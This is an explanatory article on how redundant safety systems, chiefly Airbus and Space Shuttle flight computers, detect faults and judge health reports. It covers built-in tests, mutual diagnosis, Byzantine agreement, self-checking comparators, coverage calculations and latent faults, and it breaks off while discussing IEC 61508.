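# Can a system reliably report its own health in a redundant safety architecture?

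## What is a health report, and what does a redundant system use it for?

Redundancy means giving a machine more than one way to do an essential job, so that it can lose one and keep working. Aircraft flight controls depend on it, as did the computers that flew the Space Shuttle. Spare equipment alone does not make a machine safe. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, stresses that some mechanism must also coordinate the copies and choose among them, and that a design mistake in this mechanism can make the system fail even when no part has physically broken.

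To choose well, the mechanism needs information about which copies are working. A health report is any signal that carries this information. It very often comes from the unit whose condition is in doubt, because that unit has the most direct access to its own internals. Aviation designers have long faced the problem of how far they can rely on such a signal. AI developers face a version of this problem when they ask a model how likely its own answer is to be right.

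### Three computers and one elevator

A simplified Airbus A320 serves as the example here. It has three flight computers and one control surface, the elevator, which is a hinged panel on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. A computer reads the pilot's sidestick and the motion sensors, calculates the required elevator angle, and sends an electrical command to a hydraulic actuator, which moves the elevator. Each computer, together with its sensors and its wiring to the elevator, forms a channel, a complete path from sensing to command that can control the elevator alone. Computer 1 is in control, while computers 2 and 3 run alongside it, ready to take over in that order. The real aircraft has five such computers, and *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) states that it can still fly safely on one.

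Now suppose a bit in computer 1's memory sticks at one. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause, which here is the stuck bit. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong elevator angle held in memory. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. The fault can lie dormant for a long time if no calculation uses that part of memory. Once one does, an error exists, and computer 1 fails when it sends out the wrong angle. For the aircraft as a whole, the bad command is still an internal error rather than a failure, and another part can stop it before the elevator moves far.

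### Where health reports come from

A built-in test is a check that a unit runs on itself, at power-up or in the background during flight. It typically feeds known inputs to the hardware and compares the outputs with the correct answers. Butler notes that designers commonly require these tests to catch about 98 per cent of possible faults, that most of them also raise some false alarms, and that safety-critical systems therefore seldom use them as the first line of defence.

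A watchdog timer is a simpler device, a counter that runs down to zero unless the program keeps resetting it. If the program hangs or jumps to the wrong part of memory, the counter runs out and the hardware forces a restart or passes control to a backup. The timer can't detect a program that calculates the wrong angle but still resets the counter on time.

Cross-comparison checks one channel's output against another's. If computer 1 commands nine degrees of elevator while computers 2 and 3 command about two, computer 1 is clearly the outlier. A voter, which may be a circuit or a program, combines several commands into one, for instance by taking the middle value. If one of three computers is faulty, the middle value either comes from a good computer or lies between the values from the two good ones, so it is acceptable. The voter masks the fault without any computer having to report itself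 faulty. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) describes a widely used design in which the voter's output is also the standard of correctness, and a channel that strays too far from it for too long counts as faulty.

Comparing outputs can identify a faulty computer only while there is a majority. When two computers remain and disagree, the comparison shows that something is wrong but not which one is at fault. Self-reports matter most then. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes four Shuttle computers that compared outputs and voted on one another's "health". After two failures, the remaining two had to combine comparison with self-tests.

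The selection logic is the rule or circuit that decides which channel is in control. In the running example, it picks the lowest-numbered computer whose report is healthy. Other designs combine several reports. The US patent *Fault scoring and selection circuit and method for redundant system* describes a scheme in which each of three flight computers accumulates a fault score from its self-test and from cross-tests, and the computer with the lowest total takes control. Self-test results count for more than cross-test results, so a faulty computer that passes its own test has an advantage that adverse cross-test results must outweigh.

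Health reports are also used to decide whether an aircraft is fit to leave the gate and whether a unit may return to service after a temporary disturbance. According to Butler, some designs remove a component from service at the first sign of trouble, run its built-in test, and readmit it if it passes.

### Shutting down on a fault, and operating through one

Hitt and Mulcare call a unit fail-passive if its faults produce no active effect, such as driving an elevator to its limit. They call a system fail-operational if it keeps working when part of it breaks. They give double fail-operational as the usual standard for primary flight controls, meaning that the function survives two successive faults.

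Which of these a designer needs depends on what happens when the function is lost. On the Airbus A310, computers controlled the slats, flaps and spoilers, the auxiliary surfaces on the wing. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that an uncommanded movement of these surfaces was generally catastrophic, whereas losing them altogether only gave the crew more work, so it was enough for a faulty computer to shut down. The A320 extended electrical control to every surface, so its system had to avoid ever sending a wrong command while also never ceasing to send commands. Regulators require designers to show that any combination of failures with catastrophic consequences has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

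Airbus combines units that shut down when they detect a fault into a system that keeps operating. The basic unit is the command/monitor pair, two computing lanes in one box, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command lane calculates the elevator angle and issues the order, while the monitor lane recalculates the angle. If the two results differ too much, whichever lane detects the difference disconnects the box from the rest of the system. The box therefore gives either a command that both lanes support or no command, unless the lanes share the same fault. A system with three such boxes can keep operating after two shut down, provided that the selection logic registers each shutdown.

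### One report, from the check to the switch

The stuck bit in computer 1 makes a convenient case to follow. Its command lane now calculates nine degrees and its monitor lane two.

1. The monitor lane subtracts one result from the other and compares the difference, seven degrees, with a fixed threshold.
2. The difference exceeds the threshold, but nothing happens yet. It has to persist for a set confirmation time, since a brief mismatch may be harmless.
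3. When that time runs out, relays open and cut computer 1's outputs. The monitor lane also switches off a solenoid valve on the actuator, which puts the actuator into standby.
4. Until now computer 1 has been transmitting a continuous healthy signal. That signal stops together with the outputs.
5. Computer 2, which has been running all along as a hot spare, responds to the loss of the signal by becoming active. Briere and colleagues describe the change as almost instant, with little or no jerk on the surface.

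In this sequence, computer 2 acts when computer 1's signal stops, and never examines computer 1's arithmetic. A computer that loses all power also stops transmitting, so it cannot appear to be running. A "healthy" signal means only that no check inside computer 1 has tripped and that its outputs are still connected. If computer 1 has a fault that its checks cannot detect, it keeps sending the signal.

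### Three questions behind one flag

A single "healthy" flag tends to combine three separate questions: whether the unit computes correctly, whether its commands reach the actuator, and who can remove it from control.

Comparing the lanes can reveal computing faults, but only in the variables compared and only when the difference exceeds the threshold. It cannot detect a broken wire or a jammed valve between the computer and the elevator, because both lanes would still agree on two degrees while the elevator stayed where it was. Airbus therefore adds a check that compares the measured position of the surface with the position calculated by the monitor lane. On the elevators, extra sensors on the valves give earlier warning. Depending on where the fault is, the system deactivates the actuator or shuts off the whole computer.

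Even a good design can stop distinguishing a computer's health from its actuators' health when it selects which computer is in control. On the A340-600, as Traverse and colleagues describe it, the second primary computer takes over pitch control if the first one fails or if one of the first one's actuators fails. A computer can therefore lose control of the elevator while calculating correctly. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because selection logic that ranks channels only by the quality of their computing could give control of the elevator to a computer that has no working path to it.

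Designers disagree about who or what should be wired and authorized to remove a failed unit. In the Airbus pair, either lane can disconnect its own box. Hitt and Mulcare describe systems with three or more channels in which a majority can disable the output of a failed one. Butler advises against letting one component power down another, because a fault in the shutdown circuit could then remove a healthy unit. He prefers that the good units ignore the bad one. The Shuttle requirements called for a computer marked as failed to be able to silence itself automatically, but only if the crew had enabled that function.

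Ignoring a faulty unit is enough when a downstream component can disregard its output. In the running example, if computer 1 still holds its valve open, its actuator keeps pushing the elevator regardless of how computers 2 and 3 judge its outputs. The Shuttle handled this problem in the hydraulics. Four servo channels pushed on each aerosurface actuator, so three good channels could overpower a bad one. If a pressure difference persisted, the system bypassed the differing channel without consulting any computer's health flag. With only two channels left, the bypass no longer operated, and the channels could push against each other until someone reset one by hand.

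### The two errors and their price

According to Avižienis and colleagues, any detecting mechanism can fail in two ways, by signaling a loss of function that has not occurred or by not signaling one that has. For health reports, the first is a false fault report (a working unit reported as faulty) and the second is a false healthy report (a faulty unit reported as working).

If computer 1 falsely reports itself healthy while commanding nine degrees, the selection logic leaves it in charge. Computers 2 and 3 work correctly but go unused, so the aircraft pitches as though it had no redundancy. If the false report comes from computer 3, which is only on standby, nobody notices, and the aircraft flies with one reserve fewer than its crew believes. Monitors can also fail unnoticed. Briere and colleagues describe a monitor lane that breaks passively and no longer flags any fault, which becomes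 apparent only when the command lane fails too. Their remedy is a self-test each time the aircraft powers up, at least once a day. Hitt and Mulcare add that a good preflight test deliberately trips the comparators, since they may go for long periods without tripping in normal flight.

A false fault report does less immediate harm, but it leaves the system with fewer backups. Computer 1 disconnects unnecessarily, computer 2 takes over, and the pilot may feel nothing. A second false report disconnects computer 2, and a third leaves the elevator without any control, although all three computers work. Traverse and colleagues say that three computers would satisfy the safety objectives for pitch control on the A340-600, and that Airbus fitted a fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one failed. An aircraft with exactly three has no such margin, so a false report at the gate may cancel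 the flight. Hitt and Mulcare also mention that nuisance trips gradually reduce users' confidence in the system.

### Why a stricter check trades one error for the other

Two healthy lanes never agree perfectly, because their sensors have slightly different offsets and they sample at slightly different moments. A faulty lane may be wrong by only a little, so the differences between healthy lanes overlap with the differences in pairs that include a faulty lane. A threshold anywhere in that overlap will misclassify some cases. Lowering it catches more faulty lanes but also disconnects more healthy ones.

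The confirmation time works in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lanes compare results 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, and that ordinary noise carries a healthy pair past the threshold in one comparison out of a hundred. If one excursion were enough to disconnect the computer, a healthy computer would meet the condition about 1,800 times an hour. Requiring three excursions in a row reduces this to about 0.18 times an hour (180,000 × 0.01³), and requiring five reduces it to roughly once in 55,000 hours. However, five comparisons take about a tenth of a second, during which a faulty computer still controls the elevator. The calculation also overstates the benefit, because it treats successive excursions as independent. Sensor offsets persist, so a healthy pair that exceeds the threshold once is likely to exceed it again at the next comparison.

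At Airbus, according to Briere and colleagues, the threshold and the confirmation time must be "wide" enough to avoid unwanted disconnections and "tight" enough that the aircraft can tolerate any errors that go undetected. Engineers assess how those errors affect handling and structural loads. There may be no setting that meets both conditions. Hitt and Mulcare warn that the choice becomes quite problematic when a fault requires a very fast response.

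The trade-off between false alarms and missed faults is fixed only for a given measurement. If a designer makes healthy units agree more closely, healthy and faulty readings overlap less, and both errors can be reduced together. In the extreme case, the designer synchronises the computers and gives them identical inputs, so their outputs should match bit for bit and any difference indicates a fault. But this works only if the inputs really are identical. In an example of Butler's, a faulty unit passes on a sensor value inconsistently, so one good computer receives 177 and another receives 176. Their outputs then differ, and an exact-match vote identifies the wrong computer as faulty.

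## Why can a faulty unit not certify itself?

A built-in test runs on the same hardware it checks. The processor that calculates the elevator angle also runs the test, works out the result and sets the bit that means "healthy". A fault can disrupt any of these steps. If computer 1's stuck bit is the one that holds the test result, the flag reads "healthy" regardless of the test's outcome.

A healthy report can therefore mean either that the unit works or that it has a fault that also spoils the report. A second test run by the same processor doesn't show which is true. A fault report is stronger evidence; if working units always passed their own tests, only a faulty unit could produce one. But real tests sometimes fail working units. In 2020, an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei lost all three primary flight computers to false fault reports.

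### What built-in tests catch, and what they miss

Built-in tests still work well where the checking part is separate from the part it checks. Memory is the standard example. A parity bit is an extra bit, stored with each word, that makes the number of ones even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, and the circuit that counts the ones does not depend on the damaged cell. A residue check detects arithmetic errors by comparing remainders. Dividing 14 and 9 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, so their sum, 23, must leave a remainder of 2. A single flipped bit changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3, so the remainder comes out wrong. A watchdog timer can catch a stopped processor clock only if the timer has its own clock.

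*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) lists parity errors, residue errors, memory errors and watchdog timeouts among the signals that expose defective chips in Google's data centres. It estimates that about 5,000 chips per million are defective but pass the manufacturers' tests, and that about 1,000 per million go on to corrupt data silently, meaning a program finishes normally with a wrong result. Among the processors known to do this on two of Google's platforms, the median produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 51 days.

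Testing after delivery still misses many defective machines. On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment found 12 per cent of the defective machines, and tests during service found another 29 per cent. The remaining 59 per cent were found through suspicious events in the machines' records or through checks built into users' software. Google also sent some chips it considered defective back to their vendors, who could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of them. Some of those chips may have been sound, since Google can't always tell which chip in a group is faulty.

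One reason is that many defects produce errors only in particular circumstances. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) tested over 3,000 Google servers already suspected or confirmed to be defective. Its method repeats an instruction on the same core with the same inputs and compares the two results. This found 39 per cent more defective servers than the test programs' own checks of their final output. Of the defective servers analysed, only one produced errors when a test ran a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences, in some cases a full program, so a quick test at power-up could easily miss them.

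Repeating a calculation doesn't reveal the fault in a core that gives the same wrong product every time, because the results match. Vavelidou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such errors. Finding them requires a correct answer from elsewhere, such as one computed beforehand on hardware that engineers presume to be healthy.

Even that comparison cannot detect a wrong specification. Suppose the specification limits the elevator to 15 degrees when the aircraft sometimes needs 20. The computer stops at 15, as the test expects, so the test passes. *Design and Application of Self-Testing Comparators Implemented with MOS PLA's* (Tamir and Sequin, 1984) recommends separately designed modules to expose design faults. That helps when one team makes its own mistake, but two teams that follow the same wrong specification may both build in the 15-degree limit. Checks that programmers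 write into software have the same weakness, and experiments have found that programmers differ widely in how well they write them.

### Units that test one another

If a unit can't certify itself, another unit can test it, but the tester may also be faulty. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out when mutual testing can still identify the faulty units. Engineers call their scheme the PMC model, after the authors' initials, and usually cite the 1967 journal version.

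In the model, each test consists of one unit testing another and returning 0 if it finds that unit good or 1 if it finds it faulty. A working tester is always right, but a faulty one may return either value, regardless of the condition of the unit it tests. The complete set of results is the syndrome, and the task is to deduce from it which units are faulty, given that at most *t* are. Some such limit is unavoidable because, as *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) points out, the hypothesis that every unit is faulty fits any syndrome.

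Suppose two computers, A and B, test each other, and each reports that the other is faulty. If A is faulty, B's report is correct, and A's report is arbitrary and only happened to accuse B. If B is faulty, the reverse is true. The results are the same in both cases, so no one can tell from them alone which computer to remove. Adding self-tests doesn't resolve this if the faulty computer also reports itself healthy. The last two remaining Shuttle computers were in this position, and their self-tests could resolve a disagreement only when the fault was of a kind they could detect.

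Preparata and colleagues proved that a system needs at least 2*t* + 1 units to identify up to *t* faulty units from one set of results.

To see why fewer are not enough, suppose there are at most 2*t* units, divided into two groups, P and Q, of at most *t* units each. Suppose also that the syndrome has a 0 for every test within a group and a 1 for every test between the groups.

- Suppose that all of P is faulty and all of Q works. The units in Q correctly pass one another and correctly fail P. The units in P may return anything, and they happen to pass one another and fail Q.
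- Suppose instead that all of Q is faulty and all of P works. The same results can occur, with the roles exchanged.

Both situations involve at most *t* faults and produce the same syndrome, so no method of analyzing the syndrome can distinguish them. This holds however many tests the designer adds, including tests that units run on themselves. With a single unit, the condition 1 ≥ 2*t* + 1 allows only *t* = 0, so the unit's results can guarantee a correct diagnosis only if we assume from the start that it has no fault.

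A system of 2*t* + 1 units is also enough if every unit tests every other. Suppose each unit in a loop tests the next and every result is 0. If one of them works, its result is true, so the next one works too, and so on round the loop. The units in the loop therefore all work or are all faulty. Since at most *t* units are faulty, a loop of at least *t* + 1 units must consist entirely of working ones. Such a loop always exists, because at least *t* + 1 of the 2*t* + 1 units work and they all test each other. Once the reader has found one, the test results from any of its members identify the faulty units.

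Having every unit test all the others takes many tests. Preparata and colleagues showed that a design can manage with fewer, but that at least *t* other units must test each one. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty and the limit of *t* faults would still allow one more, so no reliable result would show whether the tested unit was faulty too. Hakimi and Amin later proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974) that these two conditions, enough units and enough testers for each, are also sufficient whenever no two units test each other.

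### Three computers in a ring

The smallest system that meets both conditions for a single fault has three units. Computer A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. With at most one faulty computer, these are all the results that can occur:

| Faulty computer | A tests B | B tests C | C tests A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
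| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each faulty computer has two rows because the test it runs may come out either way. All seven rows differ, so the pattern always shows which computer is faulty, or that none is. The faulty computer can be found by going round the ring to a 0 followed by a 1. The 1 comes from a computer that its neighbour has just passed, so the computer it fails is the faulty one. In the pattern 0, 1, 1, for example, A passes B and B fails C, so C is faulty and its result for A can be ignored.

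The eighth pattern, 1, 1, 1, occurs only when at least two computers are faulty, so it shows that the limit has been exceeded. Other double faults can't be recognized this way. If A and B are both faulty, they can produce 0, 0, 1, which the table attributes to a fault in A alone. The reader would then remove A and keep B in service. If all three are faulty, the results can be 0, 0, 0, the same as for three healthy computers.

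Adding computers to the ring does not by itself extend the guarantee. Five computers are enough in number for two faults, but in a single ring only one neighbour tests each computer. Preparata and colleagues give a case in which two faulty units produce the same test results as one faulty unit. They also show that the five-unit ring reveals at least one faulty unit whenever one or two are faulty. A technician could replace that unit and run the tests again, which is reasonable in a workshop but much less attractive in flight.

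The model makes the strong assumption that a working tester is always right. According to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), some later researchers instead allowed correct units to make mistakes when testing others. The ring's guarantee then fails even for one fault. If all three units are healthy but A wrongly reports B as faulty, the results are 1, 0, 0, and the reader removes B.

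### Why agreement takes four computers

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease arrived at a larger number for a related problem, in which faulty components send conflicting information to different parts of a system. They presented it as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. Engineers now call a fault that shows different symptoms to different observers a Byzantine fault. The inconsistent sensor value in Butler's example was a Byzantine fault.

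In a flight-computer version of the story, computer 1 is in control and sends computers 2 and 3 either "hold", meaning that it keeps control, or "release", meaning that computer 3 should take over. Lamport and colleagues require all working receivers to act on the same message and, if the sender works, on the message it sent. A faulty sender could send different messages to different receivers, so computers 2 and 3 compare what they received.

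Suppose computer 1 works and sends "hold" to computers 2 and 3, but computer 3 is faulty and tells computer 2 that it received "release". Computer 2 must act on "hold", because a working sender sent it. Now suppose computer 1 is the faulty one and sends "hold" to computer 2 and "release" to computer 3. Computer 3 accurately passes on "release". Computer 2 has the same messages as before, so it again acts on "hold". By the same reasoning, computer 3 must act on the "release" it received directly. The two working computers now disagree, and computer 3 starts to drive the elevator while computer 2 still treats computer 1 as in control.

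Three computers therefore can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be faulty. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of such informal arguments and cite their earlier paper for a rigorous proof. They then extend the result to *m* faulty units. If some method worked with 3*m* units or fewer, three computers could each simulate about a third of the units and so tolerate one faulty computer, which is impossible. The minimum is 3*m* + 1, so one fault requires four units and two require seven, compared with three and five in the PMC model.

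Four computers can agree on a message even if one of them is faulty. The sender sends its message to the other three. Each receiver relays what it received to the other two, then acts on the majority of its three values. If the sender works and one receiver is faulty, every working receiver has at least two correct copies. If the sender is faulty, the three receivers all work and relay accurately, so they get the same three values and reach the same decision, though it may be wrong. Agreement on one message takes nine transmissions, three from the sender and six relays.

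Three computers are enough in the ring because there is a trusted reader. Preparata and colleagues never mention one, but their proofs assume that somebody has all the results and interprets them correctly. A faulty computer A can return a wrong result about B, but there is only one copy of that result and one reader to mislead. Lamport and colleagues allow no such reader, so the computers must reach the decision among themselves. If a perfectly reliable device took one message from computer 1 and passed identical copies to computers 2 and 3, those two would always agree and the fourth computer would be unnecessary. Preparata and colleagues also make the generous assumption that a working computer's test always exposes a faulty neighbour. In Lamport and colleagues' setting, computers 2 and 3 can't test computer 1 and must rely on messages alone.

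A shared wire can't serve as the reliable device, even though everything connected to it receives the same voltage. Lamport and colleagues explain that a faulty unit may put out a marginal voltage that some receivers read as 0 and others as 1. Tamir and Sequin describe how this can happen inside a chip, where a manufacturing error in one transistor leaves an output voltage between the levels for 0 and 1.

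Digital signatures remove the need for a fourth computer. If each message carries a signature that no other computer can forge, computer 3 cannot invent a "release" from computer 1. If computer 1 signs both "hold" and "release", the conflicting signatures prove that it is faulty, and computers 2 and 3 can apply the same fallback rule. The signature can be simple if the danger is random malfunction rather than sabotage. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a large power of two. With 32-bit numbers, a random value would match the correct signature about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Messages between working computers must still arrive, and a computer must be able to detect when one is missing, which in practice requires synchronised clocks and a time limit.

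### Who checks the checker?

In an aircraft, the trusted reader is a piece of hardware, such as a voter, the selection logic or the comparator inside a command/monitor pair. Suppose the comparator has one output wire, with 0 for "the lanes agree" and 1 for "they differ". If that wire sticks at 0, the comparator always reports agreement, even when the lanes drift apart. A second comparator that monitors the first can fail in the same way.

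Self-checking circuits are the classical answer. Carter and Schneider, whose design Tamir and Sequin take as their starting point, gave the comparator two output wires. The outputs 01 and 10 mean that the lanes agree, and 00 and 11 mean an error. In normal operation, the circuit moves between the two healthy outputs as the data change, so each wire has to carry both a 0 and a 1.

For lanes that compare two-bit words, one version behaves as follows when the lanes agree:

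| Word in both lanes | Normal output | First wire stuck at 0 | First wire stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 01 | 11 (error) |
| 01 | 10 | 00 (error) | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 00 (error) | 10 |
| 11 | 01 | 01 | 11 (error) |

Whether the wire sticks at 0 or 1, two of the four words produce an error signal even though the lanes agree. The healthy output has to vary, because if 01 were the only healthy output, a first wire stuck at 0 would look correct for as long as the lanes agreed. Carter and Schneider applied the same principle to the internal wiring. Every line takes both values over the range of normal inputs, so a line stuck at either value eventually produces 00 or 11.

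*Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes* (Anderson and Metze, 1973) extended the approach to codes in which a fixed number of wires must carry a 1. The checkers signal an error when the input breaks the code or when the checker itself has a fault, and Anderson and Metze see no need to exercise such a checker periodically. The Airbus monitor lane, by contrast, depends on its self-test at power-up.

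The guarantee covers only the faults on the designer's list. Earlier designers had mostly considered wires stuck at 0 or 1, but real chips also develop breaks, and shorts between neighbouring wires. Tamir and Sequin found that some shorts in the standard circuit never produce an error signal while the lanes agree, and can then hide a real disagreement. They propose physical remedies, such as spacing certain wires further apart and making some transistors larger.

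Timing also matters. Tamir and Sequin assume that faults arrive one at a time, and that after a fault in the comparator, enough different words pass through to reveal it before a second fault occurs. This assumption may not hold. They prove that a comparator of their two-level type needs a separate internal line for every possible word, which means 65,536 lines for 16-bit words. A line stuck at 0 is detected only when its own word comes up, so an aircraft elevator that stays between one and three degrees throughout a long cruise would leave most of the lines untested. *Low cost and high speed embedded two-rail code checker* describes a circuit that reduces this problem because it needs only two input words to test itself against a wide set of realistic faults.

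If the second fault comes too early, the protection can fail. In *Totally self-checking checker modules revisited*, Balasubramanian and Prasad (2010) found that the conventional two-rail checker no longer meets the definition of a self-checking checker when it has both a stuck line inside it and mismatched words at its input.

However well a comparator checks itself, it cannot detect an error when both lanes produce the same wrong word, as they would with the 15-degree limit. Another component also has to act on the comparator's two-wire output. In the Airbus pair, a relay with welded contacts would stay closed whether that output was 01 or 11.

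## How much does imperfect fault detection cost?

Every check described so far misses some faults. In 1969, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider showed in *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* how to include these misses in a reliability calculation. Simple calculations had assumed that a spare always takes over when the working unit fails. Bouricius and colleagues replaced this assumption with what they called coverage, the probability that the system detects a fault and recovers from it, given that the fault occurs. Engineers usually write it as *c*.

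A fault is covered only if a check detects it and a working computer takes over before the elevator moves too far. If the check detects 99 per cent of faults and the takeover then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, coverage is about 0.98.

### Why a third computer can make things worse

Suppose *n* identical computers are running, with one in control at a time. Each develops faults at a constant rate of λ per hour. Over a flight of *T* hours, the probability that a particular computer develops a fault is 1 − e^(−λT), which is very close to λT when λT is small. The aircraft can lose elevator control in two ways:

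- The system mishandles a single fault. The *n* computers together develop about *n*λT faults per flight, and the system fails to handle a fraction 1 − *c* of them, so the probability is about *n*λT(1 − *c*).
- The system handles each fault correctly but runs out of computers. All *n* must fail, which has a probability of about (λT)^*n*.

For two or more computers, the total is therefore approximately

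P(loss) ≈ *n*λT(1 − *c*) + (λT)^*n*

The formula assumes that the computers fail independently and that nobody repairs anything in flight. Identical software could make the computers fail together. The formula also assumes that any unhandled fault is fatal, even in a computer on standby. It leaves out smaller terms, such as the probability that two faults occur and the system handles only one.

Take λ = 0.0001 per hour, or one fault per 10,000 hours on average, and a flight of 10 hours, so that λT = 0.001. A single computer would then fail on about 1,000 flights in a million. With more computers, the formula gives these losses per million flights:

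| Coverage | Two computers | Three computers | Four computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9999 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.98 | 41 | 60 | 80 |

Adding a second computer greatly reduces losses in every row. At a coverage of 0.99, 20 of the 21 losses with two computers come from mishandled faults, and one comes from running out of computers. A third computer almost eliminates that one loss but adds 10 from mishandled faults, because it can also develop faults that the system may mishandle.

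Adding the third computer helps only if the risk it adds, λT(1 − *c*), is smaller than the risk it removes, about (λT)². So 1 − *c* must be less than about λT, which means coverage must exceed about 0.999 in this example. If the computers failed a tenth as often, coverage would have to exceed about 0.9999.

Aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours allows 0.01 losses per million ten-hour flights. Two of these computers can't meet that target even with perfect coverage, and three can meet it only if coverage is at least 99.9997 per cent. The built-in tests that Butler describes catch about 98 per cent of faults, so they could not provide that coverage by themselves.

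The assumption about standby computers is pessimistic for some designs. If a fault in computer 3 has no effect until computer 3 takes over, only unhandled faults in the computer in control are immediately fatal. At a coverage of 0.99, a system with two computers then loses control on about 11 flights in a million, and a system with three on about 10, so the third computer slightly reduces the risk instead of increasing it. The more pessimistic formula applies where a faulty standby channel can interfere with the others, for example by pushing on the same control surface.

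### What voting changes

A third computer can help much more if the system compares all three outputs. The middle-value voter described earlier masks the first fault whether or not a built-in test detects it. If the voter is perfect and the faults are independent, the system loses elevator control only when two of the three computers are faulty. The probability of this is about 3(λT)², or 3 in a million, compared with 30 in a million when the same three computers work one at a time with a coverage of 0.99.

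The system can also disconnect the outvoted computer. If one of the remaining two then fails, they disagree, and a self-test has to show which one is faulty. If the self-test succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the probability of losing control falls to about 0.03 in a million. To meet the aviation target, it would have to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time. Voting lowers the risk without improving the self-test, because the system now needs the test only after a second fault, which is rare.

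The response to a detected fault also affects coverage. Some designs, as Butler noted, return a component to service if it passes a test after a disturbance, which preserves a spare when the fault was only temporary. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, found that attempting such a recovery can make the system less reliable than discarding the component, unless error detection is nearly perfect. The fault may still be present and produce an undetected error. In the two-computer example with a coverage of 0.99, running out of computers causes only one loss in 21, so the benefit of preserving a spare is small compared with the risk of readmitting a faulty computer.

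### Why half of all fault reports can be false

The reliability of a health report depends on how common faults are, as well as on the quality of the test. Suppose one computer in 1,000 is faulty when the test runs. The test reports 99 per cent of faulty computers as faulty, and it also reports one healthy computer in 1,000 as faulty. A million tests would give these results on average:

| Actual condition | Reported faulty | Reported healthy | Total |
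|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Healthy | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

About half of the fault reports in this example are false (999 of 1,989), while only about one in 100,000 healthy reports is wrong. The test rarely mistakes a healthy computer for a faulty one, but there are so many healthy computers that these false alarms are about as numerous as the real faults it detects.

When the same test is used on more reliable computers, a larger share of its fault reports are false. If only one computer in 10,000 is faulty, a million tests give 99 true fault reports and about 1,000 false ones, so 91 per cent of the reports are false.

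Other evidence can make the same report far more informative. Suppose two computers disagree and nothing else shows which is wrong, so each has about an even chance of being faulty. If one of them fails its self-test, that report is correct about 99.9 per cent of the time. A healthy report is less reassuring than before and is wrong about once in a hundred times. These figures assume that the test detects this fault as well as it detects faults in general, which may not be true of faults that appear only during long sequences of instructions.

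### Faults that wait

The coverage formula assumed that every computer was healthy at take-off. A latent fault, which is present but undetected, breaks this assumption. One example is the unnoticed fault in a standby computer mentioned earlier.

A small share of undetected faults can account for most of a unit's downtime. Suppose a computer runs continuously with the same fault rate of 0.0001 per hour, and its built-in test detects 99 per cent of its faults. GE's manual for its Mark VIe industrial controller gives an expected repair time of four hours. At that rate of repair, detected faults keep the computer out of action for about 0.04 per cent of the time. Undetected faults occur at only 0.000001 per hour, but if a technician checks for them once a year, each lasts six months on average. They therefore leave the computer faulty for about 0.44 per cent of the time, which is about eleven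 times the downtime from detected faults.

Monthly checks would reduce the contribution of the undetected faults to about 0.04 per cent. After 20 years without checks, the chance that the computer had such a fault would be about 16 per cent.

GE warns that a redundant system can be less reliable than a single unit if nobody repairs its failed parts. For example, if each of three voting computers has a probability *R* of still working, at least two of them work with probability 3*R*² − 2*R*³. This is lower than *R*, the reliability of a single computer, once *R* falls below one half. At the fault rate used here, that happens after about 6,900 hours, or nine and a half months. A latent fault has the same effect as an unrepaired one, because nobody knows to repair it.

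GE recommends detecting faults as close to the output as possible. On some analog outputs, for example, its controller measures the current leaving the terminal, converts the measurement through a separate circuit, and compares it with the command. This can detect a fault in the output circuit that a test of the processor would miss, but it can't show that a valve at the other end of the wire will move.

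Engineers use an external test, called a proof test, to check whether the equipment can still perform its safety function. For example, a technician might apply a known pressure to a sensor and see whether the valve closes. A proof test can reveal a failed monitor, faults in the built-in test, and faults in parts that the built-in test never exercises. But it may take a channel out of service, and a technician can leave the channel incorrectly set afterwards. It also misses some faults, particularly if the test conditions differ from those in a real emergency.

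### What industrial and automotive standards require

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down chemical plants. Its 2010 edition defines diagnostic coverage as the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic tests detect. It calls 60 per cent low, 90 per cent medium and 99 per cent high. This measure is narrower than *c* because it leaves out whether the system recovers after detecting a fault.

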